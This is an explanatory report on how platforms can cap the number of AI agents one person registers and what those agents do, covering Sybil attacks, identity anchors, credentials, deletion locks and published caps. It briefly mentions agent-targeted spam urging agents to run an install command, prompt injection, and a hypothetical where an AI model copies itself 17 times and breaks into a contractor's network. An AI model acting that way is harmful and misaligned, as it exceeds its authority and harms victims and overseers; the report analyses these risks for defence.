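# Limits on how many AI agents one person can register on a platform, and on what those agents can do

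## How one person can run many agents, and what a cap limits

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on an online service, such as posting, buying or requesting data, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents run on a large language model, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The model plans how to make progress on a task, a surrounding program called a harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model, and the cycle repeats. No step requires a person at a keyboard, so one person can run thousands of agents at once, each with its own account on the same platform. Platforms can respond by tying every agent to its creator (the person or organisation that registers it and answers for it), by limiting how many agents one creator may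 register (an enrolment cap), and by limiting what the agents may do in a given period (an action cap).

Automated software already sends a large share of the requests that websites receive. Cloudflare, whose network stands between websites and their visitors, serves more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), dated 30 September, reports that more than half the traffic reaching those sites is automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. This is consistent with Cloudflare data on requests for web pages, 57.4% of which came from bots in June, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). But bots sent only 35.5% of all web requests, which include the images and scripts that a browser loads with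 each page, in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data. Thales (2026), a French technology group that sells protection against bots, put the share at 53% for 2025 and classed about three quarters of that as malicious. No provider sees activity across the whole web, as the analyst Rudy Yang explained to Fortune (2026), so there is no standard measure. All these figures count requests, including those from search crawlers and monitoring tools, and don't show how many agents one person runs.

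### How software registers an account

An agent account is an entry in a platform's database with a name, a profile, and a secret string called an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of addresses where a server accepts requests from programs. A program that includes the key in its request acts as that account.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best-documented case of agents gathering in large numbers. An agent registers there with a single request containing a name and a description. The server replies with an API key, a link a human can use to claim the agent, and a short verification code. To start this, a user only has to send the agent a link to a text file containing the commands for registering, reading, posting and opening new forums, as the software developer Simon Willison described in January 2026.

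Ordinary business services are also building ways for agents to sign up. WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) introduces a protocol in which a service publishes a text file on its own domain with sign-up instructions for agents. The service chooses how much to verify before it issues credentials. It can issue them immediately if the company that runs the agent provides a signed statement naming the agent's user. It can send the user a six-digit code and wait for the agent to return it. Or it can immediately issue a credential with reduced permissions and let the user enter the code later, so the agent has a working account before any human has claimed it. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that agents can open accounts and start paid subscriptions there on their users' behalf.

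Creating another agent therefore takes about one more request. The model, harness and instructions stay the same, and a short script can repeat the registration under new names and store the keys. An idle account uses no model time, so a thousand idle accounts cost about as much as one. Running the model costs money once the agents start to act, but simple jobs may not need a model. For example, a plain script with a thousand keys can cast a thousand votes without calling one. A platform that says it counts agents is really counting accounts, and it can't tell from that count whether one program or a thousand run them.

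Some platforms let only humans register agents. AgentsAccess, a small platform, requires a logged-in human account for registration, according to its documentation page *Register an agent*. Agents cannot register themselves or each other, and each human can own at most ten.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined peer-to-peer networks, in which participants' computers connect directly and protect data by storing copies with several participants. If one participant poses as many, all the copies can end up on the same machine, leaving the data unprotected. Douceur called this forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. He proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch that each participant has only one identity, except under conditions that no large system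 can meet.

When there is no authority to ask about a newcomer, a participant can test the newcomer directly by demanding something that a single party could not do twice over, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But participants have unequal machines, and the test has to be easy enough for the weakest one the system wants to admit. Douceur shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of that weakest participant can pass the test as ρ different participants. For example, if a cheap phone solves the puzzle in one minute, a server a thousand times faster can obtain a thousand identities in that minute.

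This is also the favourable case for the platform, because it assumes that everyone takes the test at the same time. If a system admits newcomers one after another, as any platform with a sign-up page does, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each new identity. Even the cheap phone can then collect 1,440 identities a day, with no upper limit on the total.

The other option is to trust existing participants to vouch for new ones. Suppose a system accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who get *q* identities through the direct test can then use them to vouch for any number of invented ones. Unless all members test newcomers at the same time, even one weak attacker with fewer than *q* identities can gain many more. The attacker shows a different name to each separate group of *q* members, and each group vouches for the name it saw. With 10,000 honest members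 and *q* = 5, the attacker can get 2,000 identities this way.

Douceur's exceptions follow from these gaps. Participants would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same time, and each identity would need more vouches than there are dishonest participants. One could perhaps arrange this among a few dozen machines in one building. Douceur claims that at large scale nobody can justify these assumptions or build a system that satisfies them.

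A platform that runs its own servers can control registration more easily than a peer-to-peer network, because nobody gets an account without going through it. But it may not know which accounts belong to the same person. The authority in Douceur's result must ensure that each party receives exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for doing so. According to the survey, this takes a manual or in-person check in practice, which can be costly at scale, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Large companies still get this wrong. Meta estimates that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of the accounts active on its services each month, and false accounts another 4% (cited in Porcelli, *Clear Human Web*, 2026).

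To tell registrants apart, most platforms rely on outside evidence, such as a phone number or an identity document. Douceur warned that a system identifying computers by their network addresses depends on the organizations that assign those addresses, even if its designers don't notice. If those organizations change their practices for unrelated reasons, the protection can disappear.

### What a cap is meant to prevent

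Inflated votes and endorsements are the harm closest to Douceur's attack. Antena 3's *Solo 4 de cada 10 visitas a internet proceden de humanos* describes click farms as structures that control many accounts or devices. They have produced false views, clicks and followers for years. A creator with 500 agents can similarly inflate the votes on a product review, and each agent needs to act only once, so a limit on actions per agent would not prevent this.

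Server overload, by contrast, depends on the total number of requests, however many agents send them. It can also happen without malicious intent. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) warns that unmonitored AI crawlers can strain servers, cause outages and raise hosting costs. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) adds that even benign automation can put a sustained load on systems designed for human visitors.

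Per-account limits don't ration scarce goods fairly when one person can hold many accounts. If a shop tries to limit each person to four concert tickets by capping sales per account, a buyer with 250 agent accounts can still buy 1,000 without breaking the limit on any of them.

Automated spam grows with the number of senders and how fast each one sends. A researcher for the security company Tenable who joined Moltbook undercover found that the incoming messages were spam. One invited the account to join a "church" by running an installation command, and another asked for a cryptocurrency wallet to settle a bet. This sort of spam is more dangerous than unwanted email because the recipients on such a network are often agents that can run the command.

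### Counting what the limits allow

The effect of the various limits is easiest to see as a multiplication:

*total actions per day = people × identities per person × agents per identity × actions per agent*

An identity here means whatever the platform accepts as one person. Each factor has its own kind of limit.

| Factor | What bounds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many people join | 10,000 |
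| Identities per person | A check, through an anchor, that each person enrols once | 1 |
| Agents per identity | Enrolment cap | 5 |
| Actions per agent per day | Action cap | 50 |

With these values, agents can take at most 2.5 million actions a day on the platform, or 250 per person. If each person can obtain 20 identities, for instance because the anchor is a phone number and phone numbers are cheap, the maximum rises to 50 million. Each person can then run 100 agents and take 5,000 actions a day, even though the platform has changed neither of its caps.

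These figures are ceilings, and most people would never bother to collect 20 phone numbers. If only 100 of the 10,000 members do, the ceiling rises 19%, from 2.5 million to 2,975,000, which an operator worried about server load could probably absorb. But if the agents can vote, those 100 people, who are 1% of the membership, can hold 10,000 of the 59,500 possible agent accounts. That is about 17%, enough to swing a close result. How much a gap in the identity check matters can therefore depend on which harm the cap is meant to prevent.

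Because the factors multiply, a strict limit on one achieves little if another is unlimited. If a platform allows 50 actions per agent but any number of agents, a creator who wants 50,000 actions can register 1,000 agents. If it allows only five agents but doesn't limit their actions, those five can act as fast as the creator's budget and the server allow. A platform can also give each identity a single allowance, say 250 actions a day, to divide among any number of agents. This limits the load from each identity but doesn't protect voting, since 250 agents with one action each can still cast 250 votes.

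### Enforced limits and requested behaviour

Only limits that the platform's server enforces belong in this calculation. With an interface-enforced limit, the server reads the API key sent with each request, looks up how many actions the account has taken in the current period, and refuses the request if the count has reached the cap. The check applies equally to a well-behaved agent, a badly written one and a plain script.

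Many apparent limits on agents are only instructions to the agent's model. For example, the Moltbook setup files that Willison described include an instruction to check in "every 4+ hours". That instruction is in a file on the creator's own computer, so the creator can change four hours to four seconds or delete the line. The model may also fail to follow it.

Websites have long had something similar in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Porcelli describes the standard behind it as a request to crawlers, not a form of access authorisation. Search Engine Journal notes that ChatGPT may bypass the file when it fetches a page for a user, and advises site owners not to treat it as access control. Weiss and colleagues call enforcement at the network level far more effective than such voluntary standards. Their employer sells this enforcement, so they have an interest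 in the claim, but the mechanism supports it, because a crawler gets nothing from a server that refuses its request, whatever the crawler's operator intended.

Requests of this kind are still useful, because they take almost no effort and reduce traffic from every creator who leaves the default settings alone. But they cannot set an upper limit on traffic, because the creators who ignore them are likely to be the ones a cap is meant to restrain.

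Server checks also have a gap, because an API key alone doesn't identify its holder. Any platform that issues keys can limit each key to 50 actions, but to limit each creator to five agents, it also needs a record of which keys belong to the same creator.

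## Linking each agent to a responsible person

To build that record, a platform first needs evidence that each registrant is a distinct person. This evidence comes from an anchor, something scarce such as a phone number or an identity document. The platform then needs a binding, a recorded or cryptographic link between that person and each of their agents. Without bindings, a platform can know that it has 10,000 distinct members but not which of them runs a given agent. If the anchor is weak, one person may hold 20 accounts, even when every agent is correctly linked to its account.

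### Evidence of a distinct person

An anchor's strength depends mostly on how hard it is to get a second one, while the difficulty of getting the first mainly determines whom the platform turns away.

| Anchor | How to get a second one | Who may lack one | What the platform learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Free, and anyone with a domain can create any number | Almost nobody online | An address that the person may use elsewhere |
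| Phone number | Buy a prepaid SIM card or rent a number | People who share a phone or have none | The number and its country |
| Social media account | Sign up again on that network | People who avoid the network or live where it is blocked | A public profile and its history |
| Payment card | Ask the bank for another card or a virtual number | People without bank accounts, many minors | Often a name and billing address |
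| Identity document | Use another type of document, a forgery or someone else's papers | People without valid papers | Legal name, birth date and photo, unless a contractor keeps them |
| Biometric scan | Recruit another person or fool the scanner | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | Anything from a bare yes or no to the scan itself |
| Deposited money | Deposit the same amount again | People who can't spare the money | Possibly only a payment address |

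Phone numbers and payment cards are useful as anchors because, as Reid and colleagues point out, someone else may already have checked the holder's identity. But a bank that has checked a customer's identity will still give that customer a second card. Social media accounts have a similar weakness, since a platform that accepts Meta's accounts as anchors also accepts the many duplicates among them.

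If a platform only checks that an identity document is genuine, the same person can still register more than once. *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes checks that the company is introducing "for a few use cases". Users must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital licences or temporary paper documents, so some people with valid legal identities will fail the check. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Someone who verifies an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number.

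The page lists preventing abuse as one purpose of these checks. It sets no limit on how many accounts a verified person may hold, and doesn't mention agents. To enforce a one-per-person rule with such a check, a company would need to compare every new document with all earlier ones and recognise when a passport and a driving licence with different numbers belong to the same person.

Biometric scans address uniqueness more directly. World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It scans a person's irises with a device called the Orb and issues a World ID, which it presents as proof of a unique human. Getting a second ID should require using another person's eyes or fooling the scanner, so this is probably the hardest anchor in the table to duplicate. It also currently excludes the most people. *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building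 for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports 18 million sign-ups, which is well under 1% of the world's internet users. At least ten countries have banned or investigated World over privacy and data concerns, and its early growth relied heavily on offering cryptocurrency for scans in the Global South. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) says World has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up. A general-purpose platform that required a World ID today would turn away most of its honest members.

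Deposits need no identity check, but because they are refundable, they deter mass registration less than their size suggests. If a platform asks for $20 per account, 1,000 accounts tie up $20,000, which at 5% interest costs about $1,000 a year, or $1 per account. The platform can make this more expensive by keeping the deposits of agents that break its rules, but only if it catches them. Deposits also have the same problem that Douceur found with computational puzzles, since a buyer with 1,000 times the spare money of the poorest member can pass as 1,000 members.

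In DefiLlama's interview *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that agents able to pay on their own can monopolise scarce goods such as tickets, so a payment layer alone can't make access fair. The foundation promotes a rival anchor, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, the argument seems right for any good that resells for more than the payment.

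### Personhood credentials

Nearly all of these anchors reveal more about a person than a cap requires. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. Its two core requirements are that an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, and that websites can't link a holder's activity across services, even if they collude with one another or with the issuer. A government could issue the credentials using its existing records, and a company could issue them after a biometric scan. The paper also suggests that holders could use them to vouch for AI agents.

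The limit applies to each issuer separately. If a platform accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to enrol five times. Accepting only one issuer prevents this, but it excludes everyone that issuer can't or won't serve, and gives the issuer a great deal of power over who may take part.

Reid and colleagues, who prepared their framework for the Australian government in August 2026, apply the idea to agents. Their suggested controls against Sybil attacks include limiting each person to one root credential, from which that person's agents would derive their own identities. They also suggest binding each agent to its principal (the person it acts for) so that other agents can see when several agents have the same principal.

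One principal can use several identities to manufacture a reputation. For example, an agent might check a stranger's record in a shared reputation system before deciding whether to deal with it. The principal behind the stranger, identity D, has also registered identities A, B and C, which have all reported good experiences with D. These reports appear to come from independent parties, and they obscure any real warning. If every identity is linked to a verified principal, the reputation system can detect that the same principal is behind all the endorsements and disregard them.

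This defence doesn't require an enrolment cap. The principal could keep four agents or 400, as long as the system counts their endorsements as one. The defence also doesn't require a real name, because a pseudonym shared by all of a person's agents is enough to group them.

On the open internet, nobody is in a position to issue credentials to every agent. Companies that run agents can identify their own but have no incentive to identify agents they don't control, and agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing certificates to almost anyone. Agent identity has no equivalent service. A single platform has an easier task because it can choose which credentials to accept and refuse to register an agent that has none.

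### Binding the agent to the person

The simplest binding is a claim link, which Moltbook used from the start:

1. The agent passes the link and the code that it received at registration to a person.
2. The person opens the link and proves control of an anchor. On Moltbook this originally meant posting the code from an account on the social network X.
3. The server finds the post and stores the agent's ID next to that of the X account.

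A claim is evidence that someone who controlled the X account accepted the agent at that time. That person may not have written the agent's instructions, and may no longer hold its key. A spammer could also send claim links to strangers and ask them to "confirm their account", and each stranger who complied would become answerable for an agent that the spammer controls. Links that expire quickly reduce this risk, as does a page that plainly states what the person is accepting. The platform also has to decide what agents can do before anyone claims them. If unclaimed agents can post freely, a creator can avoid a cap on claimed agents by leaving agents unclaimed.

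A delegated access token links an agent to the person who authorized it. OAuth, the protocol behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, lets someone give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The agent's software sends the person to the platform's login page, where they log in and approve a list of permissions, such as reading messages or posting. The platform then gives the software an access token, which often expires within an hour or so, and sometimes a longer-lived token for renewing it. With each request, the server checks who granted the token, what it permits and whether it has expired.

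An ordinary token identifies the person's account and the software, so if someone runs 40 agents on the same software, the server may receive the same details from all of them. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, calls for ways to delegate authority to agents explicitly and identify them as AI. It proposes adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth so that a server can identify which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. The server can then count agents per account. A creator could still run 40 copies behind one agent's credentials, but the server would treat them as one agent and count all their actions towards one cap.

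A signed credential can work on a site that has never dealt with the person or the agent. The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key. An issuer that has verified the person signs a statement that links the public key to that person and sets an expiry date. When the agent visits a site, it presents the statement and uses its private key to sign a fresh challenge from the site. The site then checks both signatures. Someone who copies only the statement can't pose as the agent, because they don't have the private key needed to sign the next challenge.

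The Agent Identity Protocol is a draft along these lines. In its April version, hosted by the internet standards body IETF (2026), an agent's credentials have three parts. A Credential Token identifies the agent, a Principal Token traces its authority back to a named human through a chain of delegations, and a Capability Manifest lists what the agent may do. A newer version at the IETF (2026) is still a work in progress and expires on 12 December 2026, so platforms can't yet treat it as a settled standard.

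A more elaborate link between an agent and an account doesn't by itself limit a person who can open many accounts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that combines time-limited delegation from a human with fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour. The fingerprints should expose a creator who secretly swaps the model behind an approved identity. But the humans in this scheme log in through existing systems such as OAuth. Someone with 20 OAuth accounts could apparently link agents to each of them, unless the required collateral makes this too expensive.

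### Revocation, sale and theft

Revoking access is easiest with a claim link, because the platform holds both the key and the record. Once it deletes the key, the agent's next request fails. With OAuth, the delay depends on how the server checks tokens. If it looks up each token in a central database, revocation takes effect at once. If it checks only the signature and expiry date, which is faster, the agent can continue until the token expires. An agent making one request per second could make up to 3,600 more requests with a one-hour token.

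Signed credentials are harder to cancel because the issuer may not know which sites accept them. Reid and colleagues see no reliable way to tell everyone who accepts a credential that it is no longer valid, unless a central provider stays in contact with them all. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, so agents have to renew them often, which is awkward for agents meant to run for months.

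People can also sell agents. The simplest way is to hand over the agent's key, which leaves the platform's record unchanged. The seller therefore remains answerable for whatever the buyer does with the agent, and the agent doesn't count against the buyer's cap. To handle sales properly, a platform could ask both parties to log in, check that the buyer has room for another agent, update the record and issue a new key, because the seller may have kept a copy of the old one.

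Some blockchain projects deliberately make agents easy to trade. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that represents each agent as an NFT, a unique token that its owner can transfer. Only 2 of the 13 such standards that directly concern AI agents have reached final status. Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID*, by contrast, gives each agent a non-transferable token backed by a passport check. But a seller can still give someone the private key that controls the agent, and the registry will show no change.

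A server can't easily distinguish a stolen key from one that its owner sold, because in both cases the requests carry a valid key and the log attributes them to the original creator. After a theft, the platform should cancel the key and issue a new one while keeping the agent's link to its creator. Logs of times and network addresses may help the creator dispute responsibility for the thief's actions. The April draft of the Agent Identity Protocol also includes immediate revocation for agents compromised by prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads). Revocation limits how long a compromised agent can act, though it doesn't prevent the attack.

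It is worse if someone steals the phone number or other credential that links agents to a person. A criminal who persuades a phone company to move someone's number to a new SIM card can register new agents in the victim's name and may be able to disconnect the victim's own. The platform therefore needs a way to recover identities, but this creates a loophole. If it replaces a credential reported lost without cancelling the old one, each false report gives the person an extra identity.

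### World's AgentKit

In March 2026, World launched AgentKit, a toolkit for attaching World IDs to agents. World calls the result a "human-backed agent". AgentKit works alongside x402, which The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes as a payment protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed for agents.

The person must first have an Orb-verified World ID. The agent has a wallet, which here means a key pair that can sign messages. The person registers the wallet once in AgentBook, a program on World's own blockchain that links wallet addresses to verified humans. Snow reports that a person can register one agent or many under the same World ID. AgentKit therefore doesn't limit how many agents a person has, but it lets a site count by person instead of by agent.

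Exa, a search service for AI software, explains in *What is AgentKit?* how it links an agent to a person. An agent sends a search request without an API key or payment, and the server replies with a "payment required" code and a challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous ID for the person behind the wallet. If that person has free requests left, Exa runs the search.

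Exa gives each human 100 free searches a month, shared across all of their agents, so registering more agents doesn't increase the allowance. (Exa counts requests for the contents of web pages separately.) The limit applies only to free requests. An agent that has used up the allowance can pay for more in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and requests made with an ordinary API key bypass AgentKit.

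World also tested the tool on scarce goods. It offered 500 hats through an online shop, limited to one per verified human, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and creating extra agents didn't make anyone eligible for more hats. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500. A buyer in Kyoto writes in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* that the discount covered the full price and worked once per World ID. The sale shows that per-person counting can work in an ordinary purchase, but it was a mild test because few people have reason to borrow their friends' World IDs for a free hat.

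Other services pass on less information. Browserbase runs web browsers that agents control remotely, and gives agents with a valid AgentKit proof a "Verified" browser. Its server decodes the proof, checks that it hasn't expired, identifies the wallet that signed it and looks that wallet up in AgentBook. If any step fails, an agent that has paid still gets a standard browser. Browserbase checks the proof only at the start of a session, so a later problem with the registration would have no effect until the next session. Browserbase could keep a count for each human, but the websites that the agent visits can't, because they see only a Verified browser, without the wallet or the World ID, and can't tell from AgentKit whether two visits come from agents of the same person.

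World wants AgentKit to become the accountability layer for an economy of agents, according to Unchained, but the tool supports only part of that ambition. A site that receives the anonymous human ID can refuse all agents registered to a person who misbehaved, including any registered later, but it can't bill that person or name them in a lawsuit. AgentBook also returns the same kind of ID to every site that asks, so sites that compare records may be able to link a person's agents. Stronger methods of anonymous counting avoid this.

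### Who answers for what an agent does

Pseudonyms are enough to count each person's agents, but not to establish who is legally responsible for what an agent does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that courts will need to tie every action by an AI to some human principal, which they call thin identity. They imagine a user who taps "Yes" when an AI model offers to speed up a home internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and the group breaks into a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the intrusion. A court can't consider whether any human was negligent until it knows whose agent took each action.

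Arbel and colleagues compare linking agents to people with the rules that require banks to know their customers, which tie transactions to identifiable people so that the authorities can detect fraud and money laundering. They also expect active resistance. Anyone who uses agents risks some liability, so even people who mean no harm would prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. Starting another copy of an AI model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. If they are right, few creators will choose to make their agents traceable, and platforms will have to require a link to a responsible person before registering an agent.

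The person the platform has on record may not be the one at fault. Suppose a marketing firm registers an agent on a review site. A restaurant pays the firm, an agent service runs the software, and a fourth company supplies the model. The agent posts 200 fake reviews. If the restaurant ordered them, it bears much of the responsibility. If the firm told the agent to raise the restaurant's rating by any means, the firm was careless at best. The agent service may be at fault if it leaked an access key or mixed up two customers. The model company is less obviously at fault. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a model that breaks into a network. They consider it naive to assume that the developer instructed the model to do so, and think misconduct or a mistake by a user is more likely. Other scholars would place more of the risk on developers.

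The review site can enforce its limits without settling this. Its terms can make the creator responsible for the account, which lets the site suspend the firm's agents and count them against the firm's cap. A court dividing the damages would need more evidence, such as the instructions and the agent service's logs. A useful record therefore includes the creator and, where the platform can identify them, the agent service and the person who gave the agent its task.

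Sometimes nobody did much wrong. The firm may have given careful instructions, and the agent came up with the fake reviews on its own. Arbel and colleagues think that human liability alone works poorly here, as it would if the law could punish only an employer for a crime that an employee committed on a private whim. The humans involved may also be abroad, dead or unable to pay. They propose a new legal entity, the A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and its owners would have to identify themselves. A sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land, which would give sellers a reason to report it.

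Public ownership records would also help platforms, because they could apply one cap across all the A-corps a person owns. Without such records, a person can form several companies and present each one as a separate creator. Under the A-corp proposal, owners would have limited liability, so they would normally risk only the value of their stake. A creator might respond by spreading agents over many A-corps with almost no assets. According to the proposal, however, existing legal doctrines already make owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm.

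Official guidance is less ambitious and mostly addresses organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, asks them to make humans meaningfully accountable. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which imposed no requirements but asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents. Both documents deal mainly with linking an agent to whoever is responsible for it. They offer little help to a public platform, which, unlike an employer, usually doesn't know its users and has to work out whether two accounts belong to the same person.

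Reid and colleagues advise organisations to voluntarily give their agents verifiable credentials, but acknowledge that this does nothing about agents whose operators decline. They also mention population limits as a way to contain agents that copy themselves without permission, but don't suggest how many agents one person should be allowed.

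## Limits on how many agents a person may register

Once a platform has linked each agent to its creator, it can enforce an enrolment cap by counting that creator's agents before it adds another. The count and the creation have to happen as a single step. Otherwise, a creator with four agents and a cap of five could send 100 requests at once, and all of them might pass the check before any new agent is counted.

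The harder decision is which agents to count. A stock cap limits how many agents a creator holds at one time, and it can be as low as one, as on Moltbook. A flow cap limits how many a creator makes in a period, such as a day or a month, whether or not those agents still exist. A lifetime cap limits how many a creator ever makes.

The best type of cap depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Server load comes from agents that are running now, so a stock cap, which limits how many agents a person has at once, addresses it fairly well. Votes, reviews and spam outlast the accounts that produced them, so what matters is how many accounts one person has created over time. A flow cap alone doesn't limit that total, since a person allowed five new agents a month could create 60 in a year. A lifetime cap does, but it also restricts honest users. A developer who tests and discards one agent a month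 would use up a lifetime cap of five in five months.

### Why deleting an agent shouldn't free its slot at once

Suppose a platform has a stock cap of five agents, and deleting an agent frees its slot immediately. A script can register an agent, have it vote, delete it and start again. If each cycle takes a minute, one person using all five slots can create 7,200 voters a day without ever holding more than five agents.

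The platform could cancel the votes of deleted agents, which would remove most of the benefit. But it can't recall messages people have already read, and cancelling votes would also erase the contributions of honest agents that their creators have retired.

A more general solution is to lock the slot for a while after deletion. With a 30-day lock, a creator who deletes every agent immediately can fill a slot on day 0, day 30, day 60 and so on up to day 360, which is 13 times in 365 days. Five slots therefore allow at most 65 identities in the year, compared with about 2.6 million in the example without a lock. The general rule is:

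*most identities created = slots × (days in the period ÷ days locked, rounded up)*

A 7-day lock would allow one creator 265 identities in a year, and a 90-day lock would allow 25. A platform worried about fake reviews should plan for these yearly totals rather than for the five agents a creator can hold at once.

The platform could instead start the 30-day lock when the creator registers the agent. The maximum would still be 65, but someone who had run an agent for six months could replace it on the day they deleted it. This seems better for honest users, though starting the lock at deletion has an advantage when new agents must wait before they can do much.

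Suspended agents need a stricter rule. A creator can register a replacement if a suspension frees the slot, but if the slot stays locked permanently, a creator with five slots can have at most five agents suspended. The platform also has to keep track of locked slots after creators close their own accounts, or they could return with the same phone number and five empty slots. For this, it needs to keep only the dates and a record of the anchor, not the deleted agents' posts.

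Microsoft Entra, a service for managing who and what can access an organisation's systems, frees up a user's quota gradually after a deletion. According to Microsoft, a user without administrator rights can create at most 250 objects, including agent identities. A deleted object counts in full for the 30 days in which the user can restore it, then as a quarter of an object for another 30 days. Someone who repeatedly filled the quota and deleted everything could create 250 objects at the start, 187 after 30 days, 203 after 60 days and about 200 every 30 days after that, or roughly 2,600 in a year. If deleted objects stopped counting entirely after 30 days, the total would be 3,250.

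### Idle agents and new creators

Forgotten agents count toward a cap on how many agents a person may have at once, and thieves can target their working keys. Microsoft is previewing a policy for idle agent identities, according to EntraDiff, a log of changes to the company's documentation. The system notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, so an owner who misses the notice has a year to recover the disabled agent. Administrators choose whether to turn the policy on.

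Expiring inactive accounts does little to stop deliberate hoarding, because a script can keep 1,000 accounts active by sending one request from each every few weeks. It mainly helps honest creators, who get their slots back even if they forget what they registered.

Probation means stricter limits at the start. Entra applies it to new tenants, which are separate directories where organisations keep their users and software. For its first two days, a new tenant can hold only 600 objects. Its quota then rises to 50,000, or to 300,000 if the organisation has proved that it controls an internet domain. Two days may be long enough to notice a stolen payment card or a script that has gone wrong, but an attacker who plans ahead can create tenants early and wait for the quota to rise.

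Probation can also apply to each agent. Suppose new agents can't vote for their first 10 days, and the creator has five slots, each locked for 30 days after its agent is deleted. Each slot takes 40 days to produce a voter and become free again, so the creator can produce at most 45 voters in a year. If the lock starts at registration instead, the 10-day wait overlaps with it and the maximum rises to 60.

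### Temporary agents and sub-agents

An agent can start other agents, often called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task, and may discard them within minutes. A sub-agent that uses its parent's API key counts as part of the parent and doesn't need to be registered. But a sub-agent that gets its own account, with a name and a vote, should count toward the limit of the person who registered the parent. Otherwise that person could register one agent and have it create the rest.

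Counting every sub-agent would be excessive because, with five slots and a 30-day lock, an honest agent that splits a job among six helpers would hit the cap on its first task. A reasonable rule is to count a sub-agent if other participants see it as a separate participant. For the same reason, a temporary agent should count if its votes or posts remain after it is gone.

If sub-agents get accounts that don't count toward the limit, the total number of agents depends heavily on how many levels are allowed. Five registered agents that can each start 50 sub-agents can have 250 below them. If those sub-agents can each start 50 more, the next level holds 12,500. Google Cloud allows only one level in Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for workplaces. A chat agent there can pass requests to as many as 50 sub-agents, which can't call others. This restriction is meant to keep responses fast and predictable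 and to prevent agents from calling each other in circles.

Blocks, a service where organisations publish agents for others to use, lists no maximum in its *Quotas and limits* for agents per organisation or for the length of a chain of agents calling one another. But it limits each user to 600 messages a minute, so registering more agents doesn't let a user send more.

### Numerical caps in current use

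Several large services publish caps on agents or bots. The figures below come from Google Cloud, Microsoft, Telegram's *Client configuration*, the developer documentation of the chat service Discord, and *Inference Limits*, which covers the AI services of the cloud company DigitalOcean. A Discord "app" is the entry under which a developer registers a bot. An Entra "blueprint" is a template for creating agent identities.

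| Service | Cap | Counted against | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Gemini Enterprise | 1,000 agents | User | Capacity |
| | 10,000 agents | Application instance | Capacity |
| | 0, 1 or 10 new agents a day per licence, or no limit with pay-as-you-go | All licences of one edition, pooled by project and location | Billing |
| DigitalOcean | 15, 60 or 120 agents, depending on tier | Account | Capacity and fair sharing |
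| | Unpublished number of new agents a day | Team | Capacity and fair sharing |
| Telegram | 20 bots, or 40 with a Premium subscription | User account | Unstated, partly commercial |
| Discord | 75 apps | Team | Unstated |
| Microsoft, Entra | 250 agent identities | Blueprint managed by an outside platform | Unstated, probably capacity |

None of these companies presents its cap as a defence against one person posing as many. DigitalOcean comes closest to giving a reason, saying that it wants to manage computing resources and share them fairly. Customers who need more can ask its support staff. Its combination of a total and a daily limit would slow down someone who kept deleting and recreating agents, though the company may not have chosen it for that reason.

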